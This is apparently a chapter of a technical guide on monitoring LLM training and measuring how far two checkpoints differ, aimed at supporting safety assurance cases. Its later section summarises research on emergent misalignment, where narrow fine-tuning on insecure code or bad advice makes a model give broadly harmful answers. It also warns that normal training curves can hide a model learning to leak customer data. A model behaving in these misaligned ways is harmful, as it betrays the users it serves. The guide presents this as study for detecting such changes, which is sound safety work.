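An activation is a value that a layer passes on, and engineers track the largest absolute value in each layer. In attention, the model computes a relevance score for each earlier token, $s_j = q \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d}$, where $q$ and $k_j$ are vectors with $d$ entries that it computes for the current and the earlier token. It turns the scores into weights $a_j$ that add up to 1. Engineers commonly summarize attention with the largest score and the entropy of the weights, $-\sum_j a_j \log a_j$, which is 6.9 when attention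 spreads evenly over 1,000 tokens and 0 when it all goes to one token.

Very large attention scores push the entropy towards zero, which almost eliminates the gradient through that part of the model. But some attention heads normally concentrate on a single token, so low entropy in one head is weak evidence of a problem. Fixed limits on activations are also unreliable, because Qiu and colleagues found that a maximum activation of 20 was normal in one of their two test models and a sign of failure in the other.

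### Curvature

Curvature is the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move. The Hessian is a table of these rates, with one row and one column per weight. Its largest eigenvalue, $\lambda_{\max}$, is the curvature in the direction where the loss bends most sharply, and researchers often call it the sharpness.

For a model with 7 billion weights, the Hessian $H$ would have about $5 \times 10^{19}$ entries, so nobody writes it out. Software can still multiply $H$ by any vector $v$ by computing the gradient $g$, taking its dot product with $v$ and differentiating the result, since $Hv = \nabla(g \cdot v)$. To find the largest eigenvalue, it starts with a random $v$, multiplies it by $H$, rescales the result to length one and repeats. Each multiplication stretches the sharpest direction most. If the eigenvalues are 250 and 10, a vector with equal components along the two eigenvectors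 has components in a ratio of 25 to 1 after one multiplication and 625 to 1 after two. Once $v$ settles, the factor by which $H$ stretches it is the largest eigenvalue.

Curvature limits the learning rate. For a single weight with error $x$ and loss $\frac{1}{2}\lambda x^2$, the gradient is $\lambda x$, so one step of plain gradient descent gives

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta\lambda x_t = (1 - \eta\lambda)\,x_t$$

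Each step multiplies the weight's error by $1 - \eta\lambda$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the curvature. The error shrinks only if this factor lies between $-1$ and $1$, which requires $\eta\lambda < 2$. At a learning rate of 0.01 and a curvature of 250, $\eta\lambda$ is 2.5 and the factor is $-1.5$. The weight overshoots the minimum and lands 1.5 times as far away on the other side, so an error of 1 becomes $-1.5$, then 2.25, and after ten steps about 58. At a curvature of 150, the factor would be $-0.5$ and the error would shrink toward zero.

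Real training rarely diverges this simply, because the curvature changes as the weights move. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics of LLMs* (Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues, 2026) describes how, at a constant learning rate, sharpness usually climbs to about $2/\eta$ and then hovers there. Researchers call this regime the edge of stability. A step that overshoots can land in a flatter region, where the same learning rate is stable again. The gradient also seldom points exactly along the sharpest direction, so the curvature along an actual step is usually below the maximum.

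Adam changes the limit itself. It rescales the gradient of each weight, so the relevant curvature is that of the rescaled problem, and Kalra and colleagues derive the threshold

$$\left(\frac{2}{\eta} - \gamma\right)\frac{1 + \beta_1}{1 - \beta_1}$$

where $\gamma$ is the weight decay and $\beta_1$ the momentum setting. With $\beta_1 = 0.9$ the fraction equals 19. A learning rate of 0.001 and a decay of 0.1 then give a limit of about 38,000, compared with 2,000 for plain gradient descent. Comparing an ordinary Hessian eigenvalue with $2/\eta$ in an Adam run therefore gets both sides of the comparison wrong.

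Sharpness is a poor indicator of how good the finished model is. Kalra and colleagues describe mixed evidence for some researchers' expectation that flatter solutions would work better on new data. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) adds that certain rescalings of the weights change the sharpness without changing performance on new data. An assurance case could use curvature to explain why a run became unstable, but curvature is weak evidence that the model is reliable.

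### Gradient noise scale

The gradient of a batch is an average over its examples, and another batch would give a somewhat different one. The gradient noise scale compares this scatter with the underlying signal:

$$B_{\text{noise}} = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)}{\lVert G \rVert^2}$$

The noise scale is $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)/\lVert G \rVert^2$, where $G$ is the gradient averaged over all the data and $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)$ is the total variance of the gradients of single examples. The squared norm of a batch gradient is on average $\lVert G \rVert^2 + \operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)/B$ at batch size $B$, so measuring it at two batch sizes is enough to estimate both terms. If the average squared norm is 5 at a batch size of 100 and 1.25 at 1,600, then $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)$ is 400, $\lVert G \rVert^2$ is 1 and the noise scale is 400 examples. Training on many chips provides both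 measurements with almost no extra computation, because each chip computes the gradient of a small batch before the software averages them into the gradient of the full batch.

The gradient noise scale approximates the critical batch size, which balances the number of training steps against the amount of data. The approximation is rough because it ignores differences in curvature between directions. Doubling a batch that is far below the noise scale nearly halves the number of steps needed, while doubling one that is far above it mostly wastes compute. K2-V2 recommends staying below the critical batch size, often far below, when data is the constraint. The noise scale tends to rise during training as the gradient signal shrinks, so a rise alone is not a cause for concern, but a sudden rise may come from a batch of mislabelled or unusual data.

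### From Cockpit to current tools

Cockpit, a tool Schneider and colleagues built in 2021, put many of these measurements on one screen. They argued that engineers who watched only the loss were "flying blind". Cockpit showed update sizes, gradient norms, the largest Hessian eigenvalue, a gauge that combined three tests of gradient noise, and a quantity called alpha. Alpha describes where a step lands in the local valley of the loss, with $-1$ at the starting point, 0 at the valley floor and 1 at the same height on the opposite side. Two runs can have nearly identical loss curves even though one barely moves down the valley at each step (alpha near $-1$) and the other jumps across it (alpha near 1), and they need opposite remedies. Aiming for the valley floor at each step turned out to be a poor way to get the best final accuracy.

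Few of the more elaborate measurements have been adopted for large language models. Kalra and colleagues explain that fast attention routines often lack the second derivatives needed for Hessian products, and that finding an eigenvalue can take hundreds of these products. Most studies of sharpness have therefore used networks of around 10 million weights. The K2 team mainly monitored the loss, gradient norm and weight norm.

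Kalra and colleagues propose critical sharpness as a replacement for the Hessian eigenvalue that takes less compute. It is defined as $\lambda_c = 2/\eta_c$, where $\eta_c$ is the smallest learning rate at which the optimizer's proposed update would increase the loss. The software doubles or halves a trial rate until it has bracketed $\eta_c$, then narrows the bracket, usually using five or six forward passes in total. They applied the method to saved checkpoints of OLMo-2 models with up to 7 billion weights. Critical sharpness can differ from the Hessian eigenvalue. In one small full-batch test, it stayed flat early in training while the eigenvalue was already climbing.

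A variant measures how far a fine-tuning update can go before the *pretraining* loss rises. Larger steps were possible when the fine-tuning data included more pretraining text. Scores on a mathematics test improved when training went beyond this limit, but scores on a general knowledge test were better when training stayed within it.

### Detecting and predicting loss spikes

A loss spike is a sharp jump in an otherwise steady curve. K2-V2 defines one with a score that adapts to the recent past:

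$$z_t = \frac{y_t - m_t}{1.4826\,\text{MAD}_t}$$

Here $y_t$ is the loss at step $t$, $m_t$ is the median over roughly the last 1% of the run, and MAD is the median absolute deviation from that running median. The factor 1.4826 makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation. A step with $z$ above 5 counts as a spike. With a median of 1.80 and a MAD of 0.01, a loss of 1.90 gives $z = 6.7$. If the noise were normal and independent, 1.25 million steps would produce fewer than one spike by chance.

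The great majority of K2's spikes fell in the first 40% of pretraining, and they were most frequent in the first 20%. These figures include spikes in stretches of training that the team later discarded. The team let narrow spikes pass and rolled back to an earlier checkpoint only for wide ones, which had sometimes hurt the model's test scores. One severe spike near step 464,000 triggered an automatic restart. However, the score used to detect spikes identifies one only after it has happened. If the cause had been building up for thousands of steps, it might already be present in the last checkpoint before the spike.

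Karlov and Kravatskiy (2026), in *What Can a Time Series of Loss, Weight Norm, or Neuron Activation*, tested whether logs give advance warning of loss spikes. They trained a small transformer (the type of network behind language models) to add numbers modulo 97, in four configurations. They used four runs of each configuration to set the alarm thresholds and another four to test them. They defined a spike as at least a tenfold rise in loss. A warning counted if it came within the 500 updates before a spike, so the longest lead time they could record was 500 updates. The test runs contained 23 spikes.

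In the table, "Spikes caught" is the number of spikes with a warning in that window, and "False alarms" is the number of other warnings per 10,000 updates. AUROC is the chance that a random moment shortly before a spike looks more alarming than a random moment from the other times, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Signal and rule | Spikes caught (of 23) | False alarms | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
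| Loss, roughness | 23 | 2.44 | 0.960 |
| Loss, recent minimum | 23 | 2.34 | 0.946 |
| Weight norm, correlation of successive residuals | 23 | 2.34 | 0.951 |
| Loss, estimated dimension | 22 | 2.44 | 0.949 |
| Gradient norm, recent minimum | 22 | 2.34 | 0.917 |
| Update norm, recent maximum | 15 | 2.34 | 0.788 |
| Attention entropy, recent minimum | 15 | 1.59 | 0.911 |
| Weight norm, recent minimum | 14 | 3.40 | 0.716 |
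| Attention score, recent maximum | 4 | 1.70 | 0.645 |

Roughness is the typical change in log loss from one reading to the next, divided by its overall spread. The alarm went off when roughness was low, meaning the loss was moving steadily instead of jittering. This simple rule did slightly better than the paper's method, which estimates how many independent quantities are needed to describe the recent curve.

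The false alarms matter despite the perfect scores. Over 16 test runs of 8,000 updates each, a rate of 2.44 per 10,000 updates comes to between 20 and 30 false alarms, or about one for every real spike. At that rate, a run as long as K2's would have around 300. The spikes also came from one small network on one arithmetic task, so there is little reason to expect the thresholds to work on other networks or tasks. When Karlov and Kravatskiy applied a detector of training changes from one image network to other settings without modifying it, it found 26 of 87 changes and raised false alarms in 10 of 58 unchanged runs.

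### Spectral alignment and shrinking weights

Qiu and colleagues based their warning sign, spectral alignment, on a proposed cause of loss explosions. Every weight matrix has one input direction that it amplifies most. Spectral alignment is the cosine of the angle between that direction and each input to the layer. In a healthy layer, some inputs give positive values and others negative. If nearly all the values have the same sign, the layer is pushing different inputs the same way, and the researchers show in a simplified network that training then makes the matrix amplify that direction even more.

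In the first of two reproduced explosions, a small GPT-2 model with a known numerical fault in its attention code exploded around step 11,000. The alignment in one of its matrices had become clearly lopsided by step 6,671, but the matrix's maximum amplification looked abnormal only from about step 8,000. In the second, a model with half a billion weights and too high a learning rate exploded at step 647, and its alignment was lopsided by step 76.

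The lead times of roughly 4,300 and 570 steps are long, but in both cases the researchers examined the layer's alignment after they already knew it was at fault. They also compared each failing run with only one stable run, which isn't enough to estimate a false-alarm rate. An engineer monitoring a new model would have a harder task, because they would have to watch hundreds of matrices without knowing which layer would fail.

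Li, Zhou and Xu (2026), in *Weight-norm Criticality*, explain how a falling weight norm can cause spikes. Many layers feed into a normalization step, which rescales their output to a standard size. Halving all the weights in such a layer leaves the output the same, but any given step is now twice as large relative to the weights, and the curvature is four times as high. Weight decay keeps shrinking these weights. For a fixed learning rate there is a critical norm below which steps become unstable:

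$$c^* = \sqrt{\frac{\eta\rho}{2}}, \qquad \rho = \lVert u \rVert^2 \lambda_{\max}$$

where $u$ is the layer's weights and $\lambda_{\max}$ the largest curvature within that layer. If the norm is 10, the curvature 50 and the learning rate 0.01, then $\rho$ is 5,000 and the critical norm is 5. At that norm the curvature has risen to 200, and $\eta\lambda$ is exactly 2.

In small networks with normalization, spikes coincided with long stretches below a version of this boundary that uses the curvature along the gradient. Li and colleagues filtered out brief dips, which makes the match look somewhat better. They also trained a transformer with 187 million weights at weight decay settings of 0, 0.5 and 1. Stronger decay brought more spikes, even with gradients clipped at 1, and switching decay off in the feed-forward layers removed many of them. The nonzero settings are high compared with the 0.05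 that the K2 team used. K2's weight norm fell for most of pretraining while spikes became rarer, which is compatible with the theory because a falling learning rate also lowers the critical norm.

### When training and inference disagree

Reinforcement learning has an additional source of instability. For speed, one program, the inference engine, generates the model's responses, and another, the trainer, computes the gradients. Both load the same weights, but their arithmetic differs slightly, so they give the same token slightly different probabilities. The ratio for a token is

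$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_{\text{train}}(a_t)}{\pi_{\text{infer}}(a_t)}$$

where $\pi(a_t)$ is the probability that each program computes for token $a_t$. If the inference engine gives 0.50 and the trainer 0.51, the ratio is 1.02. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing RLVR Training Instability through the Lens of Objective-Level Hacking*, use the standard deviation of this ratio over all tokens in a step as their measure of training-inference discrepancy.

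*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) has the clearest evidence that the discrepancy does harm. The researchers built an inference engine whose probabilities match the trainer's bit for bit and compared it with a standard engine in otherwise identical runs. With the standard engine, the reward of a 30-billion-weight model fell from 0.574 to 0.255 after step 280. The run with the matched engine reached 0.753.

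Dong and colleagues found that the discrepancy can grow before the usual signals change. They took a stable training setup for a model of the same size and gave extra weight to tokens that the model considered unlikely. The discrepancy grew noticeably while the gradient norm and the token entropy (how widely the model spreads probability over possible next tokens) still looked normal. Later all three became abnormal, and performance fell and did not recover. Adding 20% more weight was enough to start the growth, but random noise that favoured no particular tokens did not trigger it.

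This is a good reason to log the discrepancy, which takes little extra work because both probabilities are usually available. But the claim that the discrepancy moves first comes from reading plots of deliberately disturbed runs, without a fixed threshold or a count of false alarms. Its normal rate of growth also depends on the model. In Dong and colleagues' ordinary runs, the discrepancy rose from 0.0142 to 0.0266 in a 30-billion-weight model that sends each token through only some of its subnetworks, and from 0.0106 to 0.0108 in a conventional 7-billion-weight model. The maximum is worth logging as well as an average, because the zero-mismatch study found single tokens whose probabilities differed by a factor of about 2.7 in batches where the average difference was small.

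Other signals are less dependable here. In one of that study's runs, the reward fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 over 650 steps before the gradient norm spiked, and estimates of the KL divergence between the old and updated model stayed close to those of the matched run. *Beyond Precision* (2026) recommends watching for a surge in average response length and lowering the learning rate when one appears. That may work for runs about to collapse, but it can miss runs that learn poorly without collapsing. In the comparison of correction methods, the uncorrected run stalled at a reward of 0.74 while the better methods reached about 0.86, yet its response length and entropy barely changed.

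### What a smooth run can hide

These signals describe how the optimization is going, and a model can learn unwanted behaviour while the optimization proceeds normally. Suppose some of the customer-service company's new transcripts show staff reading out another customer's details. A model that learns to imitate those staff predicts the transcripts better, so its loss falls, and its gradients and updates look ordinary. The held-out loss also improves if the held-out transcripts come from the same source.

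Checking every training example might not be enough either. *The Order Is The Message* (LeDoux, 2026) reports an experiment that trained a small network on modular arithmetic, using the same examples in different orders. Two fixed orders led to 99.5% accuracy on new problems within 700 passes through the data, while ordinary shuffling had reached only 0.30% after 5,000. A third fixed order suppressed learning. Gradient statistics within each batch did not distinguish structured from random order. This is one researcher's result on a toy task, and it does not show that order has such a large effect on a language model. Accuracy on new problems did differ clearly between the runs, so a developer could catch an effect like this by testing checkpoints, if they had thought of the right test.

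## Measuring how far apart two checkpoints are

Training curves help engineers judge whether the optimization is healthy, but they show little about how much the model changed. To measure that change, a developer can compare two checkpoints directly, such as the customer-service assistant before and after fine-tuning on the new transcripts. Comparing their weights measures how far training moved them. Comparing their outputs measures how differently the two checkpoints respond to the same text, and comparing their activations measures how differently they process it internally. Like any other metric, each of these distances needs its own noise floor.

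### Weights

The simplest distance between two checkpoints is the length of the difference between their weights, relative to the length of the original weights:

$$d = \frac{\lVert \theta_1 - \theta_0 \rVert}{\lVert \theta_0 \rVert}$$

This is the update ratio computed over a whole stretch of training. If the original weights have a norm of 50 and the difference has a norm of 0.5, the distance is 1%. Large layers dominate the total, as they do with the gradient norm, so a breakdown by layer is worth the small extra effort.

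Two other measures of the change are sparsity, the share of weights that stayed the same, and rank, the number of independent directions in the change to a weight matrix. Changing only the diagonal of a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix leaves 99.9% of its entries unchanged, but the change can have the full rank of 1,000. Adding the same nonzero number to every entry changes all of them, but the change has a rank of 1.

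*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights had not changed, whereas supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged. The changes from reinforcement learning were spread over nearly all layers and had almost full rank. In two tests, retraining only the weights that had changed produced nearly the same model.

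Much of the sparsity in reinforcement learning's weight updates comes from rounding, so sparsity alone doesn't show that the training makes small, contained changes. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) found that about 99% of weights received a nonzero gradient at each step, while about 99% of the 16-bit values used in the next forward pass stayed the same. A weight of 0.01 has to move by roughly 0.00004 before its 16-bit value changes, but at a typical learning rate for reinforcement learning, Adam moves it by about 0.000003 per step. The 32-bit copy of the weights accumulates these small steps, and some weights eventually move far enough to change their 16-bit values. When Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) repeated their training entirely in 32-bit arithmetic for *RL's Razor*, the sparsity disappeared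 and performance was identical.

Measured sparsity also depends on the tolerance. Mukherjee and colleagues counted a weight as unchanged if it moved by no more than 0.00001, so a weight of 0.0001 could change by almost 10% and still count as unchanged. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, used a tolerance proportional to each weight and found sparsity between 36% and 92% in a largely different set of models. They argue that rounding only partly explains the sparsity. Five runs from the same starting model, with different data and algorithms, changed overlapping sets of weights. In one group of weights, the overlap averaged 58%, compared with 43% expected by chance. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that sparsity falls as training continues. A sparsity figure is therefore hard to interpret without the number format, the tolerance and the number of steps.

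### Different weights, same behaviour

A network with two hidden neurons shows why weight distance can mislead. It computes

$$f(x) = 1 \cdot \max(0, 2x) + 3 \cdot \max(0, x)$$

so its weights are 2 and 1 going into the neurons and 1 and 3 coming out. For $x = 1$ the output is 5. Swapping the two neurons gives incoming weights of 1 and 2 and outgoing weights of 3 and 1. The relative weight distance is 82%, but the function is exactly the same. Multiplying the first neuron's incoming weight by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 also leaves the function unchanged, and this time the distance is 465%.

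Large language models can also have different weights but compute the same function. Zhu and colleagues made such a change to a 4-billion-weight model by rotating and reordering parts of its attention layers, then trained it with reinforcement learning. In the altered layers, the weight changes from training overlapped with those from an ordinary run only at chance level. Fine-tuning is unlikely to swap neurons by itself, so weight distance makes more sense for comparing checkpoints of one run than for comparing separately pretrained models.

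### Outputs

To compare outputs, the software feeds both checkpoints the same fixed text and records their probabilities for the next token at every position. KL divergence measures the difference between two such distributions. With $p$ for the earlier checkpoint and $q$ for the later one, the divergence of after relative to before is

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_v q(v) \log \frac{q(v)}{p(v)}$$

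where $v$ runs over the possible tokens. Suppose there are only two tokens and their probabilities change from (0.90, 0.10) to (0.80, 0.20). Then

$$0.80 \log\frac{0.80}{0.90} + 0.20 \log\frac{0.20}{0.10} = -0.094 + 0.139 \approx 0.044$$

The unit is the nat because the logarithm is natural. In the other direction, before relative to after, the result is 0.037, so a report has to state which direction it used. The direction matters most for new behaviour. If the probability of a harmful token rises from 0.1% to 10%, after relative to before gives 0.37 nats and the reverse gives only 0.10. The choice of text also matters. If the developer scores only responses that the earlier checkpoint wrote, a new kind of response may show up only at the one token where the two checkpoints' responses would start to differ, so it makes sense to score some of the later checkpoint's responses too.

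Most reports average KL over all tokens, which can hide a concentrated change. If 10 tokens in 1,000 have a divergence of 2 nats and the rest have none, the average is 0.02. It is also 0.02 if every token shifts slightly, for example from a probability of 90% to 83.5%. A divergence of 2 nats is very large, and occurs, for example, when the later checkpoint is certain of a token to which the earlier one gave only a 13.5% chance. If those ten tokens are the ones where a reply turns into a refusal or an agreement, the change affects exactly the kind of behavior a safety claim covers. Reporting the 99th percentile and the maximum alongside the mean takes no extra computation.

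Answer flips are easier to interpret. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) defines them as the percentage of answers that change from correct to incorrect or the reverse. Accuracy can miss these changes because flips in opposite directions cancel out. The assistant declined 1,982 of 2,000 test requests for personal details. A new checkpoint could also decline 1,982 but fail on 18 requests that the old one declined, which would make 36 flips with no change in the score. Random sampling produces flips even between two runs of the same checkpoint, so the developer should switch sampling off or measure how many flips it causes.

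*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) is the most detailed study of how KL relates to flips, though it counts a flip whenever the most likely next token changes. It covers 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies of 19 models. For copies of one model tested on one text, flips rose roughly with the square root of KL. Across models and texts, the same KL could correspond to flip rates that differed fourfold, mostly because the divergence was more concentrated in some texts than in others. Total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability (0.10 in the two-token example), had a much more consistent relationship with the flip rate. The flip rate was typically 1.05 times the total variation.

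This matters when comparing figures from different reports. Felicio looked at pairs of copies whose flip rates differed by at least 10%. When the pairs came from different models and texts, the copy with the lower KL had more flips in 10.8% of cases, while the copy with the lower total variation had more flips in 1.3%. For pairs from a single model and text, the KL figure was only 0.2%. The study did not test fine-tuning, and Felicio warns against assuming that the relationship carries over. A developer who has both checkpoints can avoid the problem by counting flips directly. It helps to compute the final scores in 32-bit arithmetic, because with 16-bit scores the top two tokens were exactly tied at a median of 1.16% of positions, where the smallest disturbance could cause a flip.

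### Representations

Two checkpoints can give similar outputs while processing the prompts differently. Comparing their activations neuron by neuron has the same problem as comparing weights, because neurons can swap places. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) avoids this by comparing how each checkpoint arranges the prompts relative to one another. CKA is high if both checkpoints place the same prompts close together and the same prompts far apart.

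Let $X$ and $Y$ hold the activations of one layer in the two checkpoints, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron. After subtracting each column's mean, linear CKA is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert X^\top Y \rVert^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert \, \lVert Y^\top Y \rVert}$$

where the double bars stand for the square root of the sum of squared entries. The result runs from 0 to 1, and reordering the neurons has no effect on it. *MIPIC* (2026) gives the general version, which replaces the plain products between inputs with any chosen measure of similarity.

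CKA has several known weaknesses, including an upward bias when there are few inputs. With only two inputs, it equals 1 for any two networks that distinguish them at all. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) explains that the score tends towards 1 even for random, unrelated activations as the number of neurons grows relative to the number of inputs. Layers in language models have thousands of neurons, so comparing them on a few hundred prompts risks an inflated score. A debiased formula corrects for this.

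The same paper cites other researchers who changed CKA almost at will without changing what the network did. Shifting the activations for a subset of the inputs can also change the score. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) points out that simply rescaling a neuron can change it too. Suppose a layer has two uncorrelated neurons with equal variance. Tripling one neuron's activation and dividing its outgoing weights by three leaves the outputs unchanged, but CKA drops from 1 to 0.78. Duplicated neurons distort the score in a similar way. Noise that the network ignores can also lower CKA. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) derives that, under strong noise, CKA between otherwise identical representations falls to the order of $\sqrt{k/P}$, where $k$ is the number of meaningful dimensions and $P$ is the number of inputs. With 10 dimensions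 and 1,000 inputs, that is about 0.1.

A CKA similarity score, high or low, is weak evidence of whether anything important changed between two checkpoints. It is more useful for finding the layer where they begin to differ, before an analyst looks for the features responsible.

### From weight changes to output changes

For small changes, a standard approximation connects weight distance to KL:

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \frac{1}{2}\,\Delta^\top F \,\Delta$$

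Here $\Delta$ is the change in the weights and $F$ is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how sensitive the model's probabilities are to each weight and pair of weights. Its diagonal entry for weight $i$, $F_i$, is the average squared slope of the log-probability of the model's own outputs with respect to that weight. Keeping only the diagonal simplifies the KL estimate to $\frac{1}{2}\sum_i F_i \Delta_i^2$. Changing one weight by 0.1 therefore gives a KL of about 0.05 nats if its Fisher information is 10, but only about 0.00005 nats if it is 0.01.

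The approximation fails for large changes. For example, a model with one weight $w$ that answers yes with probability $p = 1/(1 + e^{-w})$ has Fisher information $p(1-p)$, which is 0.09 at $p = 0.90$. Lowering $p$ from 0.90 to 0.89 takes a weight change of about $-0.106$, for which the approximation gives 0.00051 nats, close to the true 0.00054. Lowering it from 0.90 to 0.80 takes a change of $-0.81$, and the approximation gives 0.030 nats, a third less than the true 0.044. Felicio checked a closely related approximation on language models with random noise and found that it held up to about 0.25 nats.

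The diagonal version also treats each weight separately, so it would predict a large effect from rescaling the neuron in the earlier example, where the changes cancel out. The full table would account for the cancellation when the rescaling is tiny, but it is as large as the Hessian and just as impractical to write out. The Fisher information also depends on the prompts used to estimate it, so an estimate from English chat can't be relied on to predict effects on computer code.

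Zhu and colleagues use the approximation in reverse, to bound the change in weights from the change in outputs. If a training step changes the outputs by at most $K$ nats, and the Fisher information is at least $\mu$ in every direction the weights moved, the length of the weight change is at most about $\sqrt{2K/\mu}$. When $\mu$ is close to zero, the bound is so large that almost any weight change satisfies it. A developer with both checkpoints can usually do better by measuring KL directly, which needs only forward passes.

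### Does distance predict forgetting?

Fine-tuning a model on a new task often makes it worse at older ones. Shenfeld and colleagues looked for a measure of distance between the model before and after fine-tuning that predicts how much worse it gets. They pretrained a small network to tell odd from even handwritten digits and to recognise items of clothing, then fine-tuned it on the digits alone and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothing. For each distance measure, they fitted a quadratic curve to predict this forgetting. The $R^2$ in the table is the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve accounts for.

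| Distance between the original and fine-tuned network | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| KL on the new task, before relative to after | 0.96 |
| KL on the new task, after relative to before | 0.93 |
| Total variation on the new task | 0.80 |
| Weight change, weighted by Fisher information | 0.58 |
| Activation change (L2) | 0.55 |
| Weight change, sum of absolute values | 0.34 |

They also constructed digit labels that allowed perfect accuracy with the smallest possible KL. Training on these labels caused less forgetting than any other method they tried, which is better evidence than a correlation that keeping KL small reduces forgetting. In language models with 3 billion weights, the $R^2$ for KL was lower, at 0.71. Reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning at the same performance on the new task. They attribute this to the model learning from its own outputs, which keeps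 it closer to where it started.

Other tests have been less favourable. *Retaining by Doing* (2025), which appeared at about the same time, found a correlation of 0.52 between KL and the loss of other skills, so a linear fit would explain only about 27% of the variation. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026), the correlation was moderately positive for one dataset and often negative for another, but the study had only six models for each combination, too few for a firm conclusion. KL on the new task still looks like a useful warning sign of forgetting, but it doesn't replace testing the old tasks.

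There is a mathematical guarantee if the developer measures KL on the old task instead. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that the average reward on an old task can change by at most

$$B\sqrt{\frac{H}{2}\,\bar{D}}$$

where rewards lie between 0 and $B$, responses have $H$ tokens, and $\bar{D}$ is the mean KL per token, before relative to after, on the earlier checkpoint's responses. With 100-token responses scored 0 or 1, a mean KL of 0.0002 nats limits the change in the success rate to 10 percentage points. At 0.02 nats the limit is 100 points, which rules out nothing. Fine-tuning would rarely be gentle enough for this to help much with long responses.

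Shenfeld and colleagues preferred to measure on the new task because a general-purpose model has too many old tasks to measure. An assurance case usually makes a narrower claim. The developer of the customer-service assistant already has test prompts about personal data and can measure KL and flips on those.

Even on the right prompts, the distance between two checkpoints doesn't show whether the model got better or worse. In one of Felicio's comparisons, two methods of removing weights from the same model produced the same KL on mathematics problems and nearly the same flip rate, but one lowered accuracy by 33.3 points and the other raised it by 4.8.

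### Small updates with large effects

A change to very few weights can considerably alter a model's abilities. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to bring a model with 8 billion weights to 91% accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, while training only 13 numbers (26 bytes in total). Supervised fine-tuning needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to reach the same performance.

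Harmful changes can also be small. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad example, such as computer code with security holes, starts to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Researchers often produce it with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to each chosen matrix. A rank-1 addition to a 5,000-by-5,000 matrix has 10,000 trainable numbers instead of 25 million. *Emergent Misalignment on a Budget* (2025) reports that applying LoRA to a single layer of a 32-billion-weight model was enough to cause the misalignment. A low rank limits the shape of the change but not its length, so an update with few trainable numbers may still move the weights a long way.

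*Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?* (Cundy, 2025) tested 18 ranks from 2 to 512, with three seeds each. Misalignment peaked at a rank of around 50 and then fell, while the model kept getting better at predicting the insecure code. This suggests that the larger updates at higher ranks don't always do more harm. The misalignment rates were only about 2%, and most of the effect came from two questions, so the position of the peak is uncertain.

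Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, found a clearer pattern in a related model of the same size. The share of responses that were coherent and misaligned fell from 10.4% at rank 1 to 1.3% at rank 64. When every weight could change, in full fine-tuning on the same data, the share was about 0.3%, although the activations moved 1.75 times as far as at rank 1. Misalignment stayed near zero when they penalised distance from the original weights during full fine-tuning, so a larger update does not seem to be what prevented it. Their explanation is that a low-rank update lacks the capacity to learn insecure coding as a separate skill and instead amplifies a harmful persona already present in the model.

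This result applies only to some conditions. The comparison across ranks used one seed, and models with 7 and 14 billion weights showed no peak at low ranks. In a separate set of five seeds at rank 32, one model showed almost no misalignment. The training data mattered more than the method. Bad medical advice produced misalignment in about 22% of responses with full fine-tuning and 25% with LoRA.

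*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why training on a narrow behaviour so easily produces general misalignment. General misalignment had a lower training loss than narrow misalignment and was more robust to disturbances. Adding a KL penalty to training produced narrow misalignment instead. Limiting KL during training may therefore prevent some of the spread, but a small KL doesn't show that a model is safe.

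The outcome of training can be as hard to summarise as the distance between checkpoints. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) measured eight behaviours in eight models fine-tuned on thirteen datasets. Some models with a low overall misalignment rate had large shifts in individual behaviours. A developer who looks for a link between distance and harm should therefore record each behaviour separately.

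### Which distance to report

The right distance depends on what the assurance case claims.

| Claim | What to report |
|---|---|
| A copied or restored checkpoint is the same model | An exact match of the weights |
| Training left certain layers alone | Weight differences for each layer, with number format and tolerance |
| The model answers a defined set of requests as before | Answer flips in each direction, plus the mean and upper percentiles of KL on those requests |
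| The model kept its older skills | Scores on the older tasks, with KL on the same tasks as support |
| The model's internal processing stayed similar | Debiased CKA for each layer, with the number of inputs and the reference-run range |
| The model did not become harmful in other areas | Test results for each behaviour, since none of these distances is enough |

The most relevant figure for the assistant is the number of requests for personal details that it used to decline and now answers. The KL on such requests could show that refusals have become less certain before the assistant starts answering any of them. Weight distance adds little evidence for this claim, though an unexpected value might reveal a mistake, such as comparing the wrong checkpoint. Distances can also help a developer decide how much of the assurance case to re-examine after a change, as long as nobody treats a small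 distance as a reason to skip the safety tests.

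## Finding what changed inside the model

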